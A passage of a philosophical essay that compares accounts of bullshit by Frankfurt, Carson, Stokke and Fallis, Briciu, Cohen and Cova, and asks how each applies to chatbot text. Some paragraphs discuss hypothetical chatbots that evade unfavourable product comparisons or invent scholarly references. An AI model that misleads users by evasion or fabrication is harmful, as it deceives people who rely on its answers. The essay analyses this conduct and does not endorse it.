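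The drawback of Reitsma's definition is that it makes deception essential again. It excludes Johnson's story about the buses if he was not trying to make anyone believe anything, and it excludes a politician who openly dodges a question. It also covers much ordinary misleading speech, including bluffing at poker, which Reitsma accepts as a harmless instance. He offers the definition as one of several meanings of "bullshitting", so he can allow that Johnson was bullshitting in another sense.

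### Why accuracy is not a defence

If Carson is right, a language model's record of true statements cannot by itself show that it is not bullshitting. Suppose the phone maker's chatbot draws on a correct specification sheet, and its statements change whenever the sheet does. In that sense it tracks the truth, and someone who checked its reply about batteries sentence by sentence would find no errors. But the politician's statements would pass the same check, and on Carson's account she is still bullshitting.

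The chatbot's omissions would be better evidence. Investigators could check whether it had battery figures for both phones. They could also vary the figures to see whether it compares the phones directly when the new one has the better battery, but answers only in general terms when the new one has the worse battery. That pattern would resemble the politician's behaviour much more closely than a single unhelpful reply, which might only mean that the chatbot lacked the figures or misinterpreted the question.

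Even so, Carson's speakers all have motives. The politician wants votes and the colleague wants to protect his friend, which is part of the reason for calling their answers evasive. A chatbot might show the same pattern because its training rewarded favourable remarks about the product, or because the company instructed it to avoid unflattering comparisons. In the second case the motive belongs to the company, whereas in Carson's examples the person with something to hide also chooses the words.

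## Stokke and Fallis, and Briciu: indifference to inquiry and carelessness about evidence

Carson's politician makes sure that every sentence she says is true, but she doesn't want to answer the questions she is asked. In 2017 Stokke and Fallis proposed a definition of bullshitting that covers her. They kept Frankfurt's idea that bullshitters are indifferent to truth, but applied it to what a statement contributes to the conversation. A speaker can be indifferent in this way and still care whether the statement itself is true.

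### Conversation as a shared inquiry

The definition rests on a model of conversation. The model's first element is the *common ground*, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's notion of the propositions that participants accept for the purposes of the conversation. Participants can accept a proposition without believing it. For example, two caterers may plan a wedding around the client's figure of eighty guests while both privately expect a hundred.

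To state something is to propose adding it to the common ground. Blečić (2020) reports in *Bending and Stretching the Definition of Lying* that Stokke therefore defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false but proposes adding to the common ground. On this definition, a student who denies cheating to a dean who knows better is lying, because she wants the dean to proceed as if she were innocent, whatever he thinks. Blečić objects that the dean may refuse to accept the denial, but the student has still proposed it.

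Each accepted proposition rules out some ways the world might be. Suppose friends planning a walk do not know whether it will rain, whether the path is flooded or whether the café is open. That leaves eight possible combinations. Each answer they accept halves the number, so three answers leave one. It is the actual one if all three answers are true, but accepting even one false answer rules out the actual situation. Stokke and Fallis use "inquiry" for this cooperative project of finding out what the world is like by sharing true information.

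People rarely try to find out everything at once, so the linguist Craige Roberts divides inquiry into *questions under discussion*, the questions that participants are trying to answer together at a given point, such as when the bus leaves. Nobody has to ask the question aloud. If one of the friends looks out of the window and says "Those clouds look bad", the question is probably whether it will rain.

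### The definition

On the 2017 definition, which Cova quotes, a speaker is bullshitting relative to a question under discussion if and only if:

1. the speaker contributes a proposition as an answer to that question;
2. the speaker is not concerned that it be an answer which the speaker's evidence suggests is true; and
3. the speaker is not concerned that it be an answer which the speaker's evidence suggests is false.

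Briciu quotes an example of this from Stokke. Lisa is planning a fishing trip to Lake Mountain View with her friends Vern and Sue. Sue says, "I really hope the fishing is good there." Lisa has no idea what the fishing is like, but she is caught up in the excitement and exclaims, "The fishing there is outstanding!"

Without asking it directly, Sue has raised the question under discussion, which is whether the fishing at the lake is good. Lisa answers that it is outstanding. She has no evidence about the fishing and has not looked for any, so she is not concerned that her evidence support her answer. She also does not want to give an answer that her evidence counts against. She is therefore bullshitting relative to that question.

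Frankfurt's account does not fit Lisa well. She cares about the truth in one sense, since she would be delighted if the fishing really were outstanding, and she is not trying to hide anything from her friends. The definition covers her because of the word "evidence". If she had relied on a magazine's catch reports, she would not have been bullshitting, even if the magazine had been wrong.

Because of the phrase "relative to", the same remark can be bullshit as an answer to one question and honest as an answer to another. Sue might also be wondering whether Lisa is looking forward to the trip, and Lisa's exclamation answers that question sincerely.

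### Evasive truths

Carson's politician meets the definition because she offers her remarks about the Supreme Court as an answer to the question about *Roe v. Wade*, without caring whether they answer it truly or falsely. A politician who said "I won't answer that" would not meet it, because she would not be offering anything as an answer.

Briciu quotes an earlier definition of Fallis's, on which bullshitters do not care whether an inquiry gets closer to the truth, gets further from it or stays where it is. This definition excludes the politician, a standard example of someone who bullshits with true statements, because she cares very much that the inquiry stays where it is. The 2017 version drops the third possibility, so a speaker can be bullshitting while working hard to keep a question open.

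Cova thinks the definition also applies to people who are not bullshitting. One is a philosophy student who knows that other specialists reject his teacher's interpretation of a great philosopher. He does not care who is right, and writes what the teacher wants to read. Stokke and Fallis could reply that an exam is not an inquiry, but Cova points out that they could then no longer count one of Carson's examples, which also involves a student, as bullshit. A better reply might be that exam questions are about what the course taught. Cova's student then gives an answer that his evidence supports, while a student who fills pages with half-remembered jargon is still bullshitting.

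Cova's other example is harder to explain away. Bob has a medical condition that gives him very good days and very bad ones. Worried friends keep asking how he is, and he habitually answers "fine" without thinking about it. His friends really want to know, so their "How are you?" is not the usual greeting that puts no question under discussion. A defender of the definition probably has to accept that Bob is bullshitting, in a mild and forgivable way.

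### Lies

Stokke and Fallis wanted their definition to exclude most lies. They restate the reason in their 2025 paper, using the example of Louise, who lies to Tom about the weather to sell him an umbrella. Louise wants Tom to accept a particular answer to the question about the weather, and she believes that answer is false. In that sense, she wants to answer the question with something she believes to be false. In another sense she does not, because she isn't after falsehood itself, as children are when they send a stranger the wrong way to the library for fun. The orator with the cherry-tree story is different, because he is not trying to get any question about George Washington answered.

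This argument does not fit the definition easily. Louise wants Tom to accept her answer, which her evidence suggests is false, but she would be just as happy if her evidence suggested it was true. On a literal reading, she is not concerned that her answer be false, so she counts as bullshitting. The definition excludes her only if "concerned" covers a liar's interest in getting a particular false answer accepted.

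In 2025 Stokke and Fallis reconsidered whether to leave her out. They discuss three options. Perhaps all ordinary liars are bullshitting, because they all have aims that matter more to them than the truth. Perhaps none are, as the 2017 paper held. Or perhaps some are, such as Louise, while others are not, such as Jerry, who pretends to be dining with his mother. The last view rests on their test of whether the speaker would have said the same thing for the same reasons if they had believed the opposite.

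Stokke and Fallis support the contrast between the two liars by imagining that each had been sincere. Even if Louise had believed her forecast, Tom could have complained that she was only saying it to sell the umbrella, but if Jerry really had been due at his mother's, it would have been odd to complain that he was only saying so to get out of dinner. They add that honest people also speak to persuade, comfort or advise, so being guided by the truth does not mean saying things only because they are true.

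However, the test would be a worse general account of bullshitting than the 2017 definition. Carson's politician passes it, because she would drop any sentence she believed to be false. Lisa probably passes too, since she would hardly have praised the lake if she had thought the fishing was poor. Stokke and Fallis use the test only to sort liars, and it works fairly well for that purpose.

### Questions that are bullshit

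Frankfurt's account concerns statements, but people also call questions bullshit. A question is neither true nor false, so nobody can be indifferent to whether it is true. *Is this a bullshit question?* (Robinson, Alfano and Astola 2025) begins with a scene from the film *My Cousin Vinny* in which a prosecutor tries to humiliate an expert witness by asking for the correct ignition timing of a 1955 Chevrolet with a particular engine. She calls it "a bullshit question" because Chevrolet did not make that engine until 1962.

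Whitcomb's *Bullshit Questions* shows how the inquiry account can explain bullshit questions. Questions can add propositions to the common ground by presupposing or implying them. Suppose people are discussing whether the queen stole some tarts, and someone who only wants to be entertaining asks, "How come the tarts aren't stolen after all?" The question presupposes that nobody stole them, and the speaker does not care whether that is true. A question can also be bullshit because of what it implies. If a colleague praises Billy as a philosophy student and someone replies, "Have you seen how good his penmanship is?", the question implies that Billy is bad at philosophy. If the speaker does not care whether he is, the question is bullshit on this account.

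Whitcomb calls such cases "shallowly interrogative", because the fault lies in a proposition that the speaker could equally well have slipped into a statement. Other cases have nothing to do with what the question presupposes or implies:

- A lawyer whose clients have often lied to him asks a new client whether she is innocent, and no longer cares whether the answer is true.
- A student asks whether Descartes was a sceptic, intending to memorise the answer for an exam whether or not it is correct.
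- Someone asks what you do for a living only to get to their own next turn to talk.
- A philosopher asks a speaker a question only to look clever.

In Whitcomb's view, these people are bullshitting because they do not care whether the answers they get will be true. Only a question can be defective in that way, and Stokke and Fallis's definition leaves this defect out because it covers only people who contribute answers. The definition is therefore narrower than their general description of bullshitting as speech marked by indifference to inquiry, which would cover all four.

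One of Whitcomb's arguments for calling these questions bullshit concerns hypocrisy. Frankfurt's Fourth of July orator takes questions after his speech, learns the next day that none of the questioners cared whether his answers were true, and angrily criticises them for it. He seems to be a hypocrite, and a natural explanation is that they bullshitted him just as he had bullshitted them. Whitcomb admits that the argument is open to dispute. Another explanation is that the orator treated his listeners as a means to an end and then objected when they treated him the same way. That would make him a hypocrite even if only statements could be bullshit.

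Robinson and colleagues define bullshit questions more strictly. The person asking must not care about the truth of the answer, must be using the question to do something other than ask, and must intend to obscure this from some audience. They count "What about her emails?", a refrain of Donald Trump's supporters in 2016, as a bullshit question because people typically used it to change the subject while seeming to ask for information. When a teacher asks a pupil, "What is twelve plus twelve?", the teacher is also doing more than asking, but does so openly and cares what the pupil knows. The required intent to obscure resembles Frankfurt's concealment condition, and it probably excludes Whitcomb's weary lawyer, who is only going through a routine.

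### Briciu's two changes

Some people repeat pseudoscience in good faith. They care whether it is true, and they want their audience to learn it. As Briciu notes, Stokke and Fallis admit that their definition does not cover such people. Briciu thinks these people are still bullshitting, and makes two changes to Frankfurt's account to include them.

The first change replaces truth with evidence. Someone who trusts his gut over every expert believes what he says and wants it to be true, but does not care whether he has evidence for it. Lisa is similar. The second change replaces indifference with carelessness, a distinction Briciu takes from Alan White. Indifference is an attitude of not caring about something, whereas carelessness is a failure to take care of something when one should. A person may care very much about not passing on a virus and still forget to take precautions.

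Briciu defines bullshitting as communicating something, by saying or implying it, while being careless about the evidence for it. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, so it applies both to a charlatan who deceives people by selling a fake cure and to a disciple who honestly recommends the cure and misleads people without meaning to.

Briciu presents this as a generalisation of Frankfurt's account, on the grounds that anyone indifferent to the truth of a claim will be indifferent to the evidence for it, and anyone indifferent to the evidence will be careless with it. The last step is doubtful. A bored fact-checker might not care whether anything in the magazine is true, but still check each claim against two sources because that is the job. She would be both indifferent and careful. If she checked her own sentences the same way, Briciu's definition would not count them as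 bullshit, although Frankfurt's account might.

### How much evidence is enough?

Briciu defines carelessness by a standard of care taken from Paul Grice's theory of conversation, which holds that people can communicate because they expect each other to follow certain maxims. One maxim is not to say things for which one lacks adequate evidence. Listeners are therefore entitled to assume that someone who makes an unqualified statement has adequate evidence for it, just as onlookers are entitled to assume that someone who walks off with a suitcase owns it. A speaker with weaker evidence can claim less by adding "apparently" or "there is a chance that".

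How much evidence is adequate depends on the subject and the context. A reliable newspaper is enough for a remark about a quarrel between two parties, but a judgment on a scientific hypothesis has to meet the standards of that science. The linguist Marta Dynel, who also analyses bullshit through this maxim, lets speakers decide what is adequate. Briciu objects that the maxim would then demand only sincerity, since speakers who think they have enough evidence could never violate it. Listeners also expect speakers to be reliable, which good intentions cannot guarantee.

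Briciu's central example is a parent who wants to know whether to have her child vaccinated. Instead of asking a doctor, she does her own "research" on the internet, and from then on she tells people that vaccines cause autism. She is not indifferent to the truth, since her child's health depends on it. She is not indifferent to the inquiry either, because she gives the answer she takes her evidence to support. But she has not met the standard for medical claims, so by Briciu's definition she is bullshitting.

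Briciu supports the verdict that the parent is bullshitting by noting that scientists and journalists regularly call such claims bullshit. That may show only that the claim is bullshit, in the sense of a defective product. As Cohen noted, an honest person can repeat bullshit without bullshitting, and many people who would call the parent's claim bullshit might hesitate to say that she is bullshitting them.

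"Careless" is not always the right word for such people either. Briciu borrows another example from the philosopher Michael Wreen, in which someone spends years on a system for beating casinos, sincerely believes it is flawless, and tours the country lecturing about it. The system is full of silly errors. The inventor lacks adequate evidence, but after so much work his problem looks more like incompetence than carelessness. Briciu treats lacking adequate evidence and being careless as the same fault. Liars can also lack evidence for what they say without being careless, since they may have examined the evidence closely before saying the opposite.

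Cova raises a different objection, using the example of John, who trusts documentaries and repeats what he learns from them. In one version he says that homeopathy can cure cancer, and in the other that it does not work. He has taken equal care in both, so on an account based on care, either both claims are bullshit or neither is, yet only the first sounds like bullshit. If John is careless, so are most people most of the time, because they also repeat what they hear from sources they trust. Briciu accepts something close to this, and ends by suggesting that bullshit may be even more common than Frankfurt thought. One could also say that a reputable documentary is adequate evidence for casual conversation. John would then not be bullshitting in either version, though in the first he would be passing on someone else's bullshit.

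Stokke takes a last test case from Jennifer Lackey. Stella is a devout Christian who believes in creationism and freely admits that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against it. When someone asks her in private about the origin of species, she answers, "God created the species." Stokke thinks she is surely not bullshitting, even though she knows she lacks evidence. Briciu replies that in private she is affirming her faith, which the maxim about evidence does not apply to. If she gave the same answer in a biology seminar, she would be claiming to know something, and most people would call it bullshit. The reply is reasonable, but it means that anyone applying the definition must first decide what kind of claim a speaker is making.

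### Different kinds of indifference

By now "indifference to truth" covers several different faults. The table shows which of them four of the speakers have.

| Speaker | Indifferent to whether the statement is true | Indifferent to whether it answers the question truly or falsely | Careless about the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Fourth of July orator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lisa, on the fishing | No | Yes | Yes |
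| Carson's politician | No | Yes | No |
| The anti-vaccine parent | No | No | Yes |

The two newer accounts overlap, but only Stokke and Fallis's covers the politician, and only Briciu's covers the parent. Anyone who is sure that both are bullshitting has to combine the accounts or accept that there are two kinds of bullshitter.

Zubia Landa (2025), in *On bullshit and lies*, proposes a taxonomy of examples and gives a different explanation of the indifference, based on what she calls discursive responsibility. Speakers usually have to answer for what they say, which pushes them to care about truth. Liars have to take on this responsibility, while bullshitters are indifferent to it and get away with their indifference because people tolerate it. Zubia Landa names three factors that may produce this tolerance: the context, how the speaker constructs the utterance, and the speaker's social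 position. For example, few people would ask a Fourth of July orator for sources, and a hint is easier to disown than a plain statement.

This proposal helps explain why people tolerate bullshit more than lies, a question Frankfurt left as an exercise for the reader. It also separates speakers whom the table groups together. The orator and the anti-vaccine parent are both careless about evidence, but the parent may be willing to answer for her claim and defend it if challenged. On a responsibility-based account, that willingness is a reason to deny that she is bullshitting.

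### What the producer has to be like

Stokke and Fallis's definition applies only to someone who contributes an answer to a shared question. The participants can have different interests, as when a buyer and a seller discuss what a car is worth while hoping for different answers. But each must be able to take up a question and propose an answer. A chatbot's reply takes the place of an answer, and the user may accept it and build on it, but it is less clear that the program has proposed anything. If it has not, the definition does not apply, even if the program has no concern for truth or falsity.

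The definition also mentions the speaker's evidence. For a person, this is roughly what they have seen, read and heard. For a language model, it could be the training text or the pages a search has just returned, or the model may have no evidence at all. An answer may contradict the retrieved pages but agree with most of the training text, so whether it is one that "the evidence suggests is true" can depend on which text counts as the evidence.

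Briciu's definition does not require the producer to have concerns. If a system can search and compare sources but fails to, an investigator could establish this from its records without deciding whether it has a mind. But an omission is careless only if someone ought to have taken the step. A hospital may be careless if it never checks whether its thermometers are accurate, but an inaccurate thermometer is not itself careless. Similarly, a pharmacy that puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about drug interactions, without giving it access to a drug database, has failed in its duty of care, whether or not a chatbot can have such a duty.

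Fisher avoids the question of who had a duty to take care by asking only whether the content has been assessed for truth at all. Briciu has to answer it, because on Briciu's definition the bullshitter is the speaker who was careless. If the duty falls on the pharmacy, the pharmacy was careless about sentences it neither wrote nor read, and it is bullshitting only if those sentences count as its own statements.

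## Cohen: text that cannot be made clear

Briciu's definition requires someone to have been careless, but Cohen describes a kind of bullshit that careful and sincere people can also produce, because the fault is in the text. His paper *Deeper into Bullshit* appeared in 2002, in a volume of essays on Frankfurt's philosophy. Frankfurt had taken his examples from everyday life, advertising and politics, but Cohen was thinking of academic prose. He was a Marxist, and he and several colleagues had formed a group popularly known as Marxists without bullshit because he was exasperated with the rival followers of the French Marxist Louis Althusser.

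Cohen analyzes bullshit in the dictionary sense of "nonsense, rubbish", whereas Frankfurt explains insincere talk. An honest person can repeat nonsense, so no particular state of mind is necessary for it, and none is sufficient either. For example, Frankfurt's Fourth of July orator might mention that Jefferson drafted the Declaration of Independence without caring whether this is true. The remark would be bullshit in Frankfurt's sense but not in Cohen's, because it is clear and true.

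### Unclarifiable unclarity

The defect that interests Cohen most is *unclarifiable unclarity*. A text has it if the text is obscure and nobody can make it clear without turning it into something unrecognisable as a version of the original. A tax regulation can be very obscure without having this defect, because an accountant can restate it in plain words and a lawyer can confirm that the meaning is the same. By contrast, one reader might explain "Time is the wound of identity" as meaning that people change as they get older, and another as meaning that memories are painful. Both explanations are clear, but there is no good reason to think that either is what the sentence means.

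This fits the way people defend authors against the charge. An admirer of Hegel or Heidegger does not usually argue that he cared about the truth, which his accusers never doubted. The admirer offers a reading on which the text makes sense. (Cohen did not think Hegel was a bullshitter, and said he knew too little about Heidegger to judge.)

Cohen distinguishes several kinds of unclarity:

- The sentence itself may be unclear.
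- The sentence may be clear, but not the reason for uttering it in that context. Cohen's example is Wittgenstein's "If a lion could speak, we would not understand him." Every word is plain, but a reader may doubt that the remark has a point that anyone could grasp.
- It may be unclear why one statement should support another. In "Electrons have no fixed position, so no text has a fixed meaning", a reader can understand both halves and still have no idea what the "so" is doing there.

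Cohen expects there are other kinds. The lion example is the hardest to reconcile with a definition that ignores the speaker, because asking for the point of a remark often means asking what the speaker was trying to do with it. The other two kinds involve only the words and how they fit together.

Honest people can produce a great deal of text that cannot be made clear. Cohen quotes Michael Otsuka's suggestion that academics who want to be profound end up writing obscurely without aiming to. Even they can see that what they write clearly is not profound, but nobody can easily show this about writing that cannot be clarified, so they feel safe in thinking that it is profound.

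Such cases support Cohen's advice to criticise the text and not its author, which he also defends as courteous and strategic. One of his prime examples is a sentence by the philosopher Étienne Balibar, whom he knew to be honest. Calling Balibar a fraud would have been unfair, and it would have let him answer by proving his sincerity without making the sentence any clearer. Cohen did believe that a lot of philosophical obscurity is deliberate, and he hoped that discrediting obscure writing would discourage the people who produce it. His advice works less well when readers have to decide whose work to trust next, because then it matters whether an author was confused or bluffing.

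### The negation test

Cohen refuses to define "clear" and doubts that anyone could do so in an illuminating way. Instead, he offers a test that he credits to Arthur J. Brown. A text is unclear if adding or removing a "not" makes no difference to how plausible it is. He reasons that someone who would react the same way to a statement and its opposite has not understood either one.

Failing the test is enough to show that a text is unclear, but a text that passes may still be unclear. Readers can prefer a sentence to its negation without understanding it. Many would probably prefer "Love is the grammar of becoming" to "Love is not the grammar of becoming" just because the first sounds warmer.

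The test also seems insufficient as Cohen words it. "The coin I tossed this morning landed heads" is exactly as plausible as its negation, yet both are perfectly clear. Cohen's explanation suggests a repair, because it mentions people's reactions as well as plausibility. Someone who had bet on the coin would react very differently to the two statements. A better test is therefore whether a reader can tell what difference it would make if one statement were true rather than the other.

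Another difficulty is deciding whose reaction counts. A beginner may find a sentence from a quantum physics textbook and its negation equally plausible, and may have no idea why the difference matters, but a physicist can explain it. Cohen accepts that people with different background beliefs will apply different standards of clarity, and replies that some of them may be wrong. That is reasonable, but it means that one reader's failure to see a difference is weak evidence that a text is *unclarifiable*, since it shows at most that this reader has not understood the text yet.

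### Poems and kōans

Good poetry may be impossible to clarify, but Cohen does not want to call it bullshit. He also wants a definition that does not depend on intentions, so he cannot exempt poems on the ground that poets offer them as poems and not as contributions to knowledge. Instead, he adds aAcondition that bullshit must lack the virtue of suggestiveness as well as being unclarifiable. A suggestive text stimulates thought and rewards several interpretations, even though it has no single meaning. Cohen thinks suggestiveness also helps to explain how academics get away with so much. Some of their obscure passages really are suggestive, and readers then expect the same of the rest.

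Kōans are a hard case for both the test and the clause. They are very short stories from Chan, the Chinese school of Buddhism known in Japan as Zen, and many consist of a student's question and a teacher's baffling answer. In one classic collection, a teacher is asked what Buddha is and replies, "the very mind is Buddha". Another answer is "mind is not Buddha". Burdge argues in *Meaning in Gibberish* that the tradition regards these answers as equally plausible, so they meet Cohen's condition for unclarity. Burdge accepts that such kōans are bullshit but denies that they are bad. In Burdge's view, they are meant to frustrate students in order to loosen their attachment to language.

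The contradictory pair may not be the best evidence. Teachers can have good reasons to give opposite answers, much as a doctor tells one patient to eat more and another to eat less. A student who had relied entirely on the first answer would certainly react to the second. A better example is the teacher who replies to the same question with "Three pounds of flax!" As with Wittgenstein's lion, anyone can understand the words, but the point is obscure.

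Cohen could still exempt the flax kōan as suggestive. Burdge objects that this would also exempt Alan Sokal's hoax article, which Cohen regarded as bullshit. Sokal, a physicist, published the deliberately nonsensical paper on quantum gravity in the journal *Social Text* in 1996 to expose what its editors would accept. The hoax taught people something about academic standards, and Burdge thinks kōans are instructive in the same way. But people learned from the hoax because the journal had printed the article. Someone who tried to interpret the text without knowing it had been published would learn little from it. Students of Chan are supposed to learn from thinking about the kōan itself, so Cohen can treat the two cases differently.

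The clause has a drawback, however, because whether a text is suggestive depends on the reader, and almost any string of words will set off some train of thought in a willing one. Cohen requires the suggestion to be valuable, but does not say how much value is enough or who should judge it.

### Frankfurt's reply

Cohen called Frankfurt's subject "just one flower in the lush garden of bullshit". As Reitsma notes, Frankfurt accepted that there is also the kind Cohen described, in which the bullshit is a product. His objections, which Princeton reprinted in the 2025 edition of *On Bullshit*, are about whether Cohen managed to define this kind and how much it matters.

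According to Prospect's *It's all bullshit* (2025), Frankfurt thought that Cohen was "hoist by [his] own petard", because he complained of unclarity but would not explain what counts as clear. This is not a strong objection, since people can recognise a clear explanation without being able to define clarity, just as they can recognise a funny story without a theory of humour. Frankfurt also asked how unclear a text has to be, and how consistently. That question is harder to answer, because a long book may contain a good argument and a few sentences that cannot be made clear. Cohen could call individual passages bullshit and judge a book by how much it contains, but he would still have to decide about passages that are only partly obscure.

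Frankfurt then asked how anyone could know that a text is unclarifiable by its nature. An original and complex work may look absurd until scholars have spent decades on it. This is a real difficulty, because to call a text unclarifiable is to say that nobody will ever clarify it, and a critic can show only that nobody has done so yet. The charge must therefore remain provisional, as must many useful claims, such as the claim that a missing manuscript no longer exists.

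Frankfurt had some success in clarifying the Balibar sentence, which describes dialectic as a form of explanation adapted to "the determinant intervention of class struggle in the very fabric of history". He suggested that it means roughly that dialectical explanations are supposed to be especially good at showing how class struggle has shaped history. This paraphrase keeps the main claim, so it is easy to recognise as a version of the original, though Cohen could protest that it loses the technical term "determinant". The sentence also passes the negation test, since a Marxist would hardly be as happy to hear that dialectic is *not* suited to explaining class struggle. Cohen probably chose a bad example, but that does not refute his definition, because Frankfurt answered the charge in the way Cohen said people should.

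The last objection is that academic obscurity matters less than indifference to truth. In *When is bullshit real bullshit?* (Dublin Review of Books, 2026), the philosopher Quassim Cassam reports Frankfurt's view that such indifference is "extremely dangerous", because civilised life depends on respect for the distinction between true and false. Academic obscurity, by contrast, may have little influence outside academia, and few people are likely to read texts that are truly unintelligible. Cohen could accept all of this and keep his definition. The prediction that obscure writing will have little influence is also questionable. According to Prospect, Frankfurt underestimated how far literary theory and postmodernism would spread beyond universities. Obscure sentences can also find a large audience if they are short and sound wise.

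### Aphorisms from a random generator

Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, studied that audience using ten sentences that nobody had composed. The sentences came from two websites that combine buzzwords at random into grammatical statements, using word lists compiled by people, one of them from the tweets of the wellness writer Deepak Chopra. The psychologists told 280 students only that the statements came from "relevant websites". The students rated each one from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). The average rating was 2.6, and more than a quarter of the students gave an average rating above 3. The ten items became known as the bullshit receptivity scale.

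The negation test, with the repair suggested by the coin toss, works on these items as follows:

1. Take one of the generated sentences: "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty."
2. Add a negation: "Hidden meaning does not transform unparalleled abstract beauty."
3. Compare them. Neither is easier to believe, and either would look at home on a poster of a sunset.
4. Check that this is not just ignorance, by asking what would be different if the first were true and the second false. For the coin there is an obvious answer, but here there seems to be none.

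The sentence is therefore unclear. To decide whether it is also unclarifiable, we have to try paraphrasing it. "People find a painting more beautiful once they know what it means" is clear, but it drops "unparalleled" and "abstract" and changes "transforms" to "improves". "Explanations spoil abstract art" fits the words about as well and means nearly the opposite. If two such different paraphrases are equally good, neither is recognisable as a version of the original.

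The same steps give sensible results for the psychologists' comparison sentences. Adding "not" to "Newborn babies require constant attention" makes it absurd, and the motivational quotation "A wet person does not fear the rain" stops making sense if the "not" is removed.

The psychologists distinguish bullshit from mere nonsense, but Cohen's definition does not. They count "Unparalleled transforms meaning beauty hidden abstract" as mere nonsense because, without grammatical structure, it does not even seem to communicate anything. Nobody can clarify these scrambled words either, so Cohen would have to call them bullshit or add that the text must appear to make sense. How a text appears is central to Cova's rival output-based analysis.

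Dalton (2016), in *Bullshit for you; transcendence for me*, objected that the generated sentences might be profound to some readers. Dalton read "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" to a friend who had studied Tibetan Buddhism for more than a decade. She found it interesting, asked who had said it, and kept thinking about it after learning that a computer had. Dalton takes "phenomena" in a Buddhist sense, as the passing thoughts and emotions that distract the mind, and reads the sentence as saying that contemplating wholeness can quiet them. Dalton compares the generated sentences to kōans and thinks it does not matter whether a sage or a computer prompts an insight.

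On Cohen's definition, this is a serious objection. If Dalton's reading counts as a version of the sentence, the sentence is clarifiable; if not, it may still be suggestive. Either way, it would not be bullshit. Dalton does not make the same claim for every item, and got nothing from one about a "quantum soup". Readers bring a great deal to poems, so it is not enough to reply that Dalton and the friend supplied all the wisdom from what they already knew of Buddhism. Cohen also cannot exclude the computer's sentence on the ground that no poet wrote it.

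Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2016) replied in *It's still bullshit* that bullshit depends on how it is produced, not on how readers interpret it. Following Frankfurt, they held that the sentences were bullshit however profound anyone found them, because the websites assembled them without any concern for truth. They also reanalysed their data to see whether more reflective people were better at finding meaning in the sentences. People who did better on a test of reasoning errors tended to rate the sentences as less profound, and the tendency was stronger for the five items that participants had rated most profound (a correlation of −0.36) than for the five they had rated least profound (−0.23). This is evidence against the idea that good reasoners see more in such sentences, but it doesn't show whether a Buddhist might.

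Wilson (2025), in *Rethinking Bullshit Receptivity*, argues that psychologists should frame these studies with Cohen's concept rather than Frankfurt's. He agrees that randomly generated sentences count as bullshit on Frankfurt's definition, but the random generation doesn't explain why people respond to them as they do. People respond to the sentence in front of them, so the studies test whether they find unclarifiable statements profound. Wilson thinks this framing also leads to better hypotheses. One draws on the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Someone may similarly feel they have understood an aphorism and never try to put it into other words.

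The 2015 results support Wilson. In a second study, Pennycook and colleagues added ten of Chopra's real tweets, chosen for their vagueness. People who rated the generated sentences as profound also tended to rate the tweets as profound, with a correlation of 0.88, and the psychologists merged the two sets into one scale. Yet, as the philosopher Neil Levy points out in a blog post, they had no evidence that Chopra was indifferent to truth. Levy says that Chopra might care deeply whether his statements are true, and that the psychologists would have done better to cite Cohen.

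However, Wilson's proposal makes the researchers' work harder. Under Frankfurt's definition as they applied it, they could classify a sentence as bullshit by showing which website had generated it. Under Cohen's, they would have to check whether each sentence was suggestive and whether it could be clearly paraphrased, and they might have to discard some of Dalton's favourites. The proposal also concerns only how readers respond, so someone who wanted to know why people spread such sentences would still need to ask about motives.

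### Faulty text that is perfectly clear

The generated aphorisms are good evidence that Cohen's central account does not require the producer to have any attitude. A critic can test a sentence, try to paraphrase it and consider whether it is suggestive without knowing whether a person, a random generator or a language model produced it. This makes the account attractive to anyone who, like Gunkel and Coghlan, wants to analyze machine text by its output.

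The weakness of Cohen's account is that language models usually write clearly. The chatbot's list of five invented articles on theories of truth (A) is false and useless, but the titles are intelligible and the claim that the articles exist is easy to understand. A user may find "this article exists" and "this article does not exist" equally plausible, but still understands the difference, because a library search will find the article only if it exists.

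Critics had noticed a similar gap years before ChatGPT appeared. Maes and Schaubroeck, in *Different Kinds and Aspects of Bullshit*, point out that astrologers may sincerely believe in what they do and predict an earthquake on a definite date. Most people would call the prediction bullshit, although it is clear and the astrologer is not indifferent to truth. Maes and Schaubroeck turn to Cohen's passing remark that other defects can also be enough to make a text bullshit. He names two. One is argument that is "grossly deficient either in logic or in sensitivity to empirical evidence". The other is "irretrievably speculative comment", for which he borrows David Miller's example, the claim that people think about sex far more today than they did a century ago. The claim is clear and has no logical flaw, but nobody could ever find out whether it is true.

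Both defects occur in machine text. If a chatbot's essay concludes from three anecdotes that a vaccine is dangerous, and never mentions the large trials that found otherwise, a reader can see from the page that the argument is grossly deficient. A chatbot's claim that medieval peasants daydreamed less than office workers do would be as speculative as Miller's example. A reader can make both judgments without deciding whether the chatbot has a mind.

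Cohen's analysis still doesn't cover the invented articles. They are not speculative, since anyone can check them in a minute, and a bare list of articles contains no argument that could be deficient. One could extend the first defect from arguments to single statements and say that the list is insensitive to the evidence in library catalogues. But then the wrong opening year for the bridge (E) may be insensitive too, if the council's records give the right one. The two cases differ because the system looked for evidence about the bridge but invented the articles, which is a fact about how it produced the text. Cohen never says that his list of defects is complete, so a follower could add fabricated references to it. To keep the analysis output-based, the follower would have to explain why a made-up article is worse than an ordinary mistake without referring to how the text was produced.

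## Cova and Wyatt: text that seems to contribute more than it does

A follower of Cohen could keep adding defects to the list but would still have to explain what they have in common. Cova's proposed answer is that bullshit at first seems worth much more than it turns out to be. Even a statement that is clear and true, or that its author carefully checked, can have this fault.

### True bullshit, written with care

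In a cartoon by the French artist Gotlib, a man in a restaurant orders "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence" and gets sardines in oil. Cova calls such names "truth-tracking" bullshit because the menu's writer chooses them to fit the food, so an experienced diner can guess what is coming. Venison would have had a different name, perhaps "the hunter's delight on its farandole of greeneries".

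CVs provide more examples. A student who spent two months typing questionnaire answers into a spreadsheet describes the job as "Responsible for data management, integration and integrity" at a professor's laboratory. Someone who once made a speech in the street outside a United Nations building claims to have presented their work in front of the UN. Applicants who write like this avoid outright falsehoods because they don't want to be caught lying.

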